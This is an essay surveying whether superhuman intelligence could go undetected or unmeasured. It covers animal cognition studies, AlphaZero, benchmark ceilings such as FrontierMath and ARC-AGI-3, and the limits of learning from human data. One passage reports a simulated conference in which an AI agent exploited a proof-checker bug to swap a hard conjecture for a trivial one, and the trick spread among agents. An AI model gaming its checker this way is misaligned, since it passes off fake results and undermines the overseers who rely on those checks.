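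However, Ayumu had practised for many sessions before being compared with humans who had not practised. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. In a 2010 paper, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students substantially outperformed Ayumu after practising. Collins reviews this work in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* and concludes that the claim of superior working memory is unsupported. Two people are a small sample, but enough to refute the claim that humans cannot do the task.

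Matsuzawa was unimpressed by the critical papers, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) describes him waving one of them and saying that he could not believe it. Chimpanzees have also reportedly reached 80% with eight numerals at the same speed, which would be more impressive, but a fair comparison would need people with as much practice. Forgetting does not explain all of the drop in chimpanzees' scores on the memory task as numerals were added, because in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, the animals did worse with more numerals even when the numerals stayed visible.

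The elephants' test hid an ability, while Ayumu's made a difference in the amount of practice look like a difference between species. We can therefore overestimate an unfamiliar kind of mind as well as underestimate it. Even if Ayumu's advantage had been real, it would have been limited to one task.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters had not found

In chess, the hidden knowledge belonged to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by self-play and is far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that human players did not have.

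AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero rated best with worse lines it had evaluated, and looked for patterns in the numbers that separated the best line from the worse ones. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions and testing it on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

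Finally, they recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each one tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

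In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a small pawn move that weakened the position of Black's king, and then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, the weakness allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, but here the benefit was long-term.

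Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and a "correct" answer meant the move that AlphaZero chose. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, which would have helped to test this.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's network contains many human chess concepts, although it never saw a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different model, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers.

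AlphaZero is the best case for the appeal to discovery, since it outplays every human and has real knowledge that people had not perceived. But people already knew it was better because it won, before they discovered its concepts. Without those wins, the grandmasters might have dismissed its ideas as mistakes. The grandmasters also seem to have learned some of the concepts, which suggests that people were able to understand them even though they had not perceived them.

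### Abilities that appear when the question changes

Language models have repeatedly proved more capable than their first test scores suggested. In the best-known early example, from 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems. On one set of problems, the accuracy of an OpenAI model rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. They had not retrained the model, which could already work through such problems but did not do so when asked in the usual way.

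*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much of a model's knowledge does not appear in its answers. Asking a model how many theorems it knows produces inconsistent or exaggerated answers, so the paper instead counts how often each theorem or disease appears in the model's answers and applies a version of Turing and Good's method. If many items appear only once, the model's knowledge probably includes many more that have not yet appeared. In the paper's experiments, models typically expressed only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, and counting the hidden part changed which models ranked highest.

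So a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, at least until people have tried several ways of asking. Comparisons between AI and humans that rely on a single prompt may underestimate AI. But the hidden abilities in these examples, such as doing school arithmetic and naming known theorems and diseases, were ordinary by human standards.

### Failed searches and false discoveries

The argument from past discoveries relies on a biased record, because people remember the hidden things that turned out to exist. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred the existence of an unseen planet from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and observers found Neptune close to where he predicted. He later used similar reasoning about Mercury's orbit to infer another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it does not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually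 explained Mercury's orbit without it.

Estimating a probability from past discoveries requires counting the wrong guesses, such as the planet Vulcan, as well as the right ones, such as Neptune. Ten real discoveries out of twelve guesses would strongly support the next guess, while ten out of ten thousand would support it very weakly. Nobody has made such a count, and it is not clear how anyone could, since most wrong guesses leave no record.

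People have also mistakenly thought they had discovered intelligence. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans could not do arithmetic, but he did have an ability that nobody had noticed. He was responding to tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

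How much a failed search counts against a hypothesis depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to there being a hidden intelligence in some place. If a search that would have found it 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. If the search had only a 1% chance of finding it, the probability hardly changes. The lack of a confirmed radio signal from another civilisation is therefore limited evidence that none exist, because astronomers have examined only a small part of the sky and of the radio spectrum.

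If the hypothesis is that there is an intelligence no test could ever detect, no observation could support it and no failed search could count against it. This is close to Davidson's point about untranslatable speech. A more useful hypothesis names a particular system and a change in the test that should reveal its ability. Foerder and colleagues tested a hypothesis of this kind when they gave the elephants something to stand on, and the result could have proved them wrong.

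### Whether a general test for intelligence is possible

A test that could identify every intelligent system would solve the problem of unperceived intelligence, at least for machines whose programs people can inspect. Yampolskiy thinks Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out such a test. According to the theorem, no single method can determine for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A program's behavior here means the output it gives for each input.

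Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. Fox (2024) disagrees in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. The theorem applies only to traits that depend entirely on a program's inputs and outputs, and some traits that depend on how a program works are easy to check. For example, one can find out whether an idealised computer has exactly ten internal states by reading its description and counting them.

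Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had given the same answers but taken a year over each, people would probably have thought it less intelligent. On this view, adding enough pointless loops to an intelligent program could make it unintelligent without changing its answers. Rice's theorem would then not cover intelligence.

This does not prove that a general test exists, because some traits that depend on how a program works are undecidable too. Fox concludes that the question will stay open until somebody defines intelligence more completely and formally.

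Undecidability would support the argument from past discoveries less than it seems to. Even if no method can identify intelligence in every program, people can still recognise it in particular ones, just as programmers know that many of their programs eventually stop, although no method can tell this for every program. Undecidability would guarantee that any fixed test makes mistakes or gives no answer for some possible programs, but it would not show that anyone has built or met an intelligent system that the tests miss, let alone one more intelligent than we are.

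### The argument from finding ourselves human

Pereira (2017) uses the fact that we are human as evidence that greater minds are rare in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*. This is anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the kind of observer one happens to be. Suppose 95% of people have one variant of a gene and 5% have another. If you know which variant you have, but not which is common, you should think yours is probably the common one. Pereira applies the same reasoning to minds.

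Humans are not typical if every conscious animal counts equally, because other animals vastly outnumber us. Pereira therefore gives more weight to minds with more consciousness, so a person counts for much more than a mouse.

1. If people create one AI that is as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse, many more will follow.
2. Those AIs would have most of the consciousness that ever exists.
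3. We should expect to be fairly typical, so most consciousness probably does not belong to such AIs.
4. Therefore people will probably not create one.

The effect could be strong. As a simplified example, suppose you start with even odds on two futures. In one, all consciousness is human. In the other, superintelligent machines have 99.9% of it and humans have the rest. If you treat yourself as a random sample of all consciousness, your chance of being human is 100% in the first future and 0.1% in the second. Finding that you are human should cut the probability of the second future from 50% to about 0.1%.

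Pereira uses an example from the philosopher John Leslie to argue that minds that do not exist yet can affect what we should believe now. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later century. Someone who has an emerald but does not know which century it is should bet on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald did so, five thousand would win and three would lose. The example is convincing, but it depends on not knowing the century, and people today know that they live before any superintelligent machines.

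The calculation also depends on the reference class, the group from which you treat yourself as a random sample. Pereira chooses the widest possible one, all conscious observers across space and time. If the group includes only humans, your chance of being human is 100% in both futures, and the odds stay even. The odds also stay even if the group is people who do not yet know whether superintelligence will ever exist. Philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing the group, so the argument cannot be stronger than the case for Pereira's choice.

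The weighting raises a similar doubt. Pereira introduces it because humans would otherwise be wildly untypical, so using it partly assumes that we are typical, which the argument depends on. The weighting also makes consciousness essential, but a machine could far exceed people at everything they do without being an observer. Pereira's argument gives no reason to doubt that people could build such a machine.

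## Whether tests built around human performance set a ceiling

Most comparisons between machines and humans depend on tests that people write and mark. Even a system far more intelligent than any human can score no higher than full marks on such a test. A test's measurement ceiling is the point above which it can no longer tell better systems apart. This ceiling limits what people can learn about a system's ability but need not limit the ability itself.

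### How a test stops measuring

Test writers usually need to know the answers to their questions, so even their hardest questions are ones that somebody can already answer. Some tests are deliberately easier. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers considered a game only if at least two of ten members of the public could finish it the first time they saw it.

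Marking also limits what these tests can measure, because a marker who cannot follow a brilliant proof may reject it or give it the same mark as a merely good one.

The answer key may also contain mistakes. If 5% of its answers are wrong, the mistakes fall at random, and a system's own errors never match them, the system will score 95% of its true accuracy.

| Truly right | Score on the test |
|---|---|
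| 96% | 91.2% |
| 99.5% | 94.5% |
| 99.95% | 94.95% |
| 100% | 95% |

The system in the first row makes eight times as many errors as the one in the second, but its measured error rate is only 1.6 times as high (8.8% against 5.5%). The second system makes ten times as many errors as the third, but on a test of 1,000 questions their scores would differ by about four questions, which could be luck. A system that scored well above 95% would have to repeat some of the mistakes in the answer key.

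Error rates in real tests can be much higher than 5%. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the right answer had been marked wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

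Scores defined relative to people run out in a different way. For each level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the official scoring rule that *VISTA* (2026) sets out is

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

where *a* is the number of actions the machine took and *h* is roughly the median number among people who finished the level on their first try. If people needed 20 actions, a machine that needs 40 scores 25%. A machine that needs 18, 10 or 5 scores 115% in each case, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

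The designers sensibly capped scores so that one 2-action exploit on a 20-action level would not dominate the average. They first set a stricter cap of 100% per level, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players who easily beat the human baseline on every other level could then miss full marks because of one poor level.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached the ceiling. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run that scored 98.6% while using 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. Another run, with a different setting for how much the model reasons, scored 99.9%. Even if the model had needed only a tenth as many actions, neither score could have risen much. *VISTA* therefore also reports total actions, to separate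 runs that tie on the official score.

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is also a modest standard. The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the testers did not choose for puzzle skill. A score of 100% means that a machine learns these games about as efficiently as a typical person who finishes them. It does not show how the machine compares with the best human players.

### When the test also does the training

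A measurement ceiling can become a ceiling on ability when the same test or human graders also supply the training signal. In the example with 5% wrong labels, giving the true answer every time earns 95% of the available reward, while reproducing the key, mistakes included, earns 100%. Training on that key would push a system that already answered every question correctly toward repeating the key's mistakes.

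Random mistakes in the labels do less damage than systematic ones. Random mistakes can't be predicted from the question, so a system that has learned the general pattern still does best by giving the true answer, and it can end up more accurate than its labels. But if all the markers share a misconception, the system can learn that too.

Human raters can create the same kind of ceiling. If they cannot tell an excellent proof from a good one, they reward both equally, and training does not favour the excellent one. If they prefer whichever proof reads better, training improves the writing rather than the mathematics. AlphaZero did not have this limit because the rules of chess determined who won, so nobody had to understand its moves.

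A test can set a ceiling even if developers never train on it. They often use test scores to decide which version of a model to keep, and if two versions get full marks, the scores don't show which is better.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

If human level were a natural stopping point, AI would tend to improve until it matched people and then stall. AI Impacts has collected evidence on this by measuring how long AI took to go from weak to strong human performance. AI Impacts (2020) covers draughts and the computer game StarCraft. Two other pages, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), cover Go and sorting photographs into categories.

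| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

AI continued to improve beyond the top of the human range in Go and on ImageNet. Go programs became superhuman in 2017 and were still improving when AI Impacts collected its data in 2020. The ImageNet record kept rising for five years after it passed a trained human's score. The StarCraft figure stops at high professional level, so it cannot show whether progress stalled there.

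This record is good evidence against a general barrier at human level, but the tasks are not a random sample. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by AI Impacts, quotes the original request for "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans". A list compiled this way cannot include a skill at which machines stalled just below human level.

The long crossing times also count against a popular argument that the human range is narrow. Because the brains of the slowest and the cleverest people are almost identical, the argument goes, the two must be close together on the scale of possible intelligence, so AI will pass from one to the other very quickly. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) replies that the cleverest people's brains may have the same design as everyone else's but be in better working order. Grace imagines a yard of rocket cars,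 some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing one takes an afternoon. An inventor whose first home-made car reaches two miles per hour still has perhaps two centuries of work to do before it matches a working rocket car, even though the broken ones go no faster.

Harmful mutations could produce this kind of variation in ability among people. New mutations keep appearing as natural selection removes others, so people would differ somewhat even if a better brain were very hard to design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and that AI surpassed dead humans years ago, yet this did not mean it was about to surpass living ones. A commenter objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters. Grace answered that clever and less clever brains must also differ in important ways that can't be seen in their structure.

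Grace's argument is about how fast AI will cross the human range, not whether anything lies above it. If anything, it supports the claim that something does. If the cleverest people are the least damaged copies of one design, the best human performance shows how well that design works when little has gone wrong, but it doesn't show what a different design could do.

### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4

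Mathematics is a more recent example, with much faster progress. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The later scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

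| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

Some of the rise must come from the corrections, since even a perfect solver could not have scored 97.6% on a test with so many errors. The errors may also have made earlier models look more limited than they were. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated a cap on what models of that time could solve. In 32 runs, GPT-5 had solved only one problem that no other run had solved. The cap probably partly reflected real gaps in ability, but no one knew then how many of the unsolved problems had faulty answers.

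Another possible concern is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Of the 43 corrected problems, 41 are private, and Astra solved 40 of those (97.6%), so its success cannot depend on the problems OpenAI had seen.

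Results on Tier 4 show no sign of a plateau at the level of a professional mathematician. Few mathematicians, if any, could solve 40 of these problems, because they come from so many branches of mathematics. But human experts wrote every problem and knew, or thought they knew, the answer, so the test cannot show whether Astra is slightly or vastly better than a team of those experts. A stronger model could now solve at most one more problem. The problems also ask for an answer that a computer can check, often a single number, so a high score is weaker evidence of the ability to prove new theorems or to choose which questions are worth asking.

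### When a human test hides what a machine can do

A test designed for people can also underrate machines that score well below its ceiling, much as tests that suited primates underrated elephants. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes *performance*, how well a system does on a task, from *competence*, what it could do under ideal conditions. Researchers readily accept that a language model can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, but they less often consider that a model can have the ability and still fail.

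Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake *auxiliary oversight*. In one of their examples, researchers found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Andrew Lampinen repeated the comparison after giving the models a few worked examples, and the models did as well as the people or better.

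A model's answer can also depend on how much time it has to compute. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user chooses before it answers. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and asked whether this meant the jars or the glow sticks inside them. The model preferred the jars after a few repetitions, but settled on the correct answer, the glow sticks, after more.

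The second bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not understand addition, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. But a model with a general method of adding can add, even if no person uses that method. The bias matters for superintelligence because a system that far exceeds humans might well do so by methods humans do not use.

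Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with humans, but they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition that every mind must meet. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) likewise questions the assumption that language models should take tests originally made for humans.

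A defender of a model could abuse this argument by blaming every failure on the test. Millière and Rathkopf therefore accept the excuse only if the extra demand actually makes performance worse and is separate from the ability being tested. The second condition can be hard to apply. For example, models did badly at completing letter patterns when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as a failure of analogy, while others blamed the models' poor counting. Either could be right, since solving the puzzle requires keeping track of positions in the new alphabet.

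GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% with the standard setup, in which the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It reached 99.9% with a setup that also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. People keep their train of thought between moves, so the second setup looks like the fairer comparison. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with the standard one, and it now publishes both scores.

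### Measures with no human at the top

**Ratings from contests between machines.** The Elo system, which chess players use, rates competitors by their results against each other. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1. Suppose program A is rated 400 points above the best human, B is 400 above A, and C is 400 above B. C's rating is 1,200 points above the human's, even if C has never played a human. B and C are also as easy to tell apart as A and the human.

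Elo ratings still have limits. Two perfect chess players would have the same rating, so the scale can't measure any ability beyond perfect play. Elo also represents strength as a single number, so it can't correctly predict results among three players if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Being better at one game is also weak evidence of greater intelligence across a wide range of environments.

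The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a common scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The index has no fixed maximum, but it needs a steady supply of harder tests, because a test can't separate models that all get full marks.

When a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a program can check every step. The check works just as well when the proof is too long or strange for any human to follow. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually far easier than following the proof.

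Nobody has an answer key for unsolved problems, so a machine that solves one has done something no person had done. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them, and all were open in August 2026. A model has a budget of $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one in Lean, which checks the proof by machine.

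Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) and four other models solved none. Tier 4 and the Erdős test both consist of hard mathematics, yet Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 and almost none of the Erdős test. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.8% and 83.0% on Tier 4 but both scored zero on the Erdős test, which shows that a test can be too hard to measure differences between models, as well as too easy.

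The 3% also depends on the rules. Astra solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a known result that was missing from Lean's library. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI.

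An unsolved problem is not necessarily beyond human ability. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous one may be solvable with a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. Some other tests of this kind require an object that a computer can check, such as a particular graph. One such test's developers estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. If they are right, the highest possible score is between 60% and 90%, but nobody knows the exact figure. The Erdős test mostly avoids this problem because a disproof counts as a solution, though a few conjectures could turn out to be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms.

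An examiner who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes still find a mistake by checking whether a system's answers are consistent. If a forecasting system gives a 70% chance that a treaty will pass and a 40% chance that it will not, at least one figure is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. But passing this check does not show that the answers are good, since a system that answered 50% to every such question would also pass and would be useless.

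A computer can also write the questions. Genewein and colleagues point to SuperARC, which generates tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity and tests whether a system can compress and predict them. For example, a program of 20 instructions might print a sequence of numbers, and the system has to continue the sequence or find a short program that produces it. The examiner can make the task harder by using a longer program, and no human has to be able to solve it. The system might even improve on the examiner's answer by finding a shorter program.

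A more complex question is not always a better one, because the most complex sequences are random and no intelligence can predict them. Useful tasks have a pattern that is deep but possible to find. Even these tasks test the ability to find patterns in data, which is only part of what people mean by intelligence.

### The Evaluation Problem

Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem and list it among the main possible bottlenecks between AGI and ASI. Developers need feedback that covers general intelligence, arrives often enough to guide improvement, and still works when no human can do the task. Genewein and colleagues warn that without such feedback, attempts to improve AI, including AI systems' attempts to improve themselves, may stall or go wrong.

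A system that goes wrong may be worse than one that stalls, because strong systems find the faults in whatever scores them. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents reported the cheating and eventually organised a boycott. The checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used guards against this particular trick by requiring the proved statement to match the original exactly.

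None of the measures above meets all three requirements.

| Measure | Works beyond human level | Gives frequent feedback | Covers general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo between machines | Yes, up to perfect play | Yes | No, one kind of contest at a time |
| Machine-checked proofs | Yes | Yes, if there are easier problems to start with | No, mainly mathematics and software |
| Unsolved problems | Yes | No, successes are rare | Only if they come from many fields |
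| Consistency checks | Yes, for finding errors | Yes | Broad, but cannot confirm that answers are right |
| Tasks graded by complexity | Yes | Yes | Partly, through prediction and compression |

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways forward. One is to automate test writing, for example by having one AI set problems for another, but nobody knows how to make a practical set of such tests cover general intelligence. The other is to judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are closer to what people care about, but the feedback is slow and noisy.

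Designing a superintelligence from its foundations would not avoid the problem, because even if the system learned without any human data, its makers would still need a way to tell whether each version was more intelligent than the last.

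## Whether learning from human data sets a ceiling

Language models learn first from human writing, and many people conclude that they cannot get much beyond the human level. If this human-data ceiling exists, it bears on the design claim, because it would be a reason to build superintelligence some other way. It would not count against the existence claim, because it would limit only one training method rather than intelligence in general.

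### The imitation argument

1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write.
2. The best possible predictor matches human output exactly, mistakes included.
3. A system that matches human output is no better than the humans who produced it.
4. Therefore a model trained this way cannot exceed humans.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves that learning from human data does set a ceiling under strict conditions. Suppose several experts answer every kind of question equally often, and a model learns the frequencies of their answers perfectly. If the model then gives each answer as often as the experts did, its average score equals the average of their scores, so it cannot beat the best of them.

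Real models need not meet these conditions. Users can set them to give the most common answer every time. Experts write mostly about their own subjects, and people ask models questions that nobody in the training data answered.

Another problem with Premise 3 is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them. A model that has read only "8,633 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest. A perfect predictor of human text could therefore do things that the writers could not. So pretraining keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, though real models are far from perfect and won't necessarily acquire such skills.

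### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 101 such experts, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time. But if the experts all made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

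A language model can take this kind of vote without anyone counting. If 70% of the experts in its training data answer yes, it learns to give "yes" a probability of 70%. A setting called temperature controls how the model picks an answer from these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it answers yes 70% of the time. At lower temperatures it picks the most likely answer more often, and near zero it almost always answers yes.

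Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models on chess games from Lichess, using only games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the written moves and result of each game, but no board, rules or ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature near zero. On the Elo scale, which is close to the one Lichess uses, a 500-point lead means an expected score of about 95%. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position, but by more than five in some. This fits the idea that weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

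The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. As evidence, they found that players in the 1500 data chose less varied moves in the same position. Alternatively, a small model playing without a board may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from, since none of the three models did.

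The experiment refutes the imitation argument as a general rule, but strong human players are rated far above 1500. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a world of people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. Averaging worked here too. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made random errors, the model got more than 80% right.

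A model can also benefit from experts who share misconceptions, provided that the experts write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 50% of the time, and a doctor is the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 70%. If the lawyer writes nine-tenths of the texts about law and the doctor writes nine-tenths of those about medicine, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the texts scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts.

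The hardest questions required facts from two experts. For example, one expert might know which town Ann works in and another might know who its mayor is, but neither could name the mayor of the town where Ann works. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it got over 60% right.

Averaging and selection can at most give a model the best answers already in its sources. Such a model would outperform any individual, since nobody is an expert in everything. But a well-run team can pass each question to the member who knows most about it, so the model would fall short of ASI, which has to outperform such teams. Combining facts can go further by producing answers that nobody had. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills.

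### Learning from a checker

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics with known answers or programs with tests. The reward depends on correctness rather than resemblance to human answers, so the imitation argument does not apply to this stage or to AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

A narrower remaining worry is that a model can only reinforce solutions it already finds sometimes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in a widely used method that has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each solution's reward with the average. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

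Researchers study this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. For a single problem that the model has a chance *p* of solving on each try, the expected value is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the model's chances as follows.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
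|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one try, the trained model is much better. With 100 tries, the untrained model is better, because it nearly always solves A and usually solves B, which the trained model never solves.

### Sharpening old abilities or adding new ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had sharpened abilities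 the base model already had.

Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. They also found that a model could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's written reasoning. They limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time, and suggested that better exploration or more interaction with an environment might change it.

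One response was to train for longer. ProRL, a training recipe developed largely at the chipmaker Nvidia, does this on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep the model exploring. Its developers argued that it expands what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which several of those developers co-wrote, tested this claim question by question, often allowing thousands of tries. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, ProRL raised success on the first try from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version of the ProRL model kept its lead over the base model however many tries the researchers allowed.

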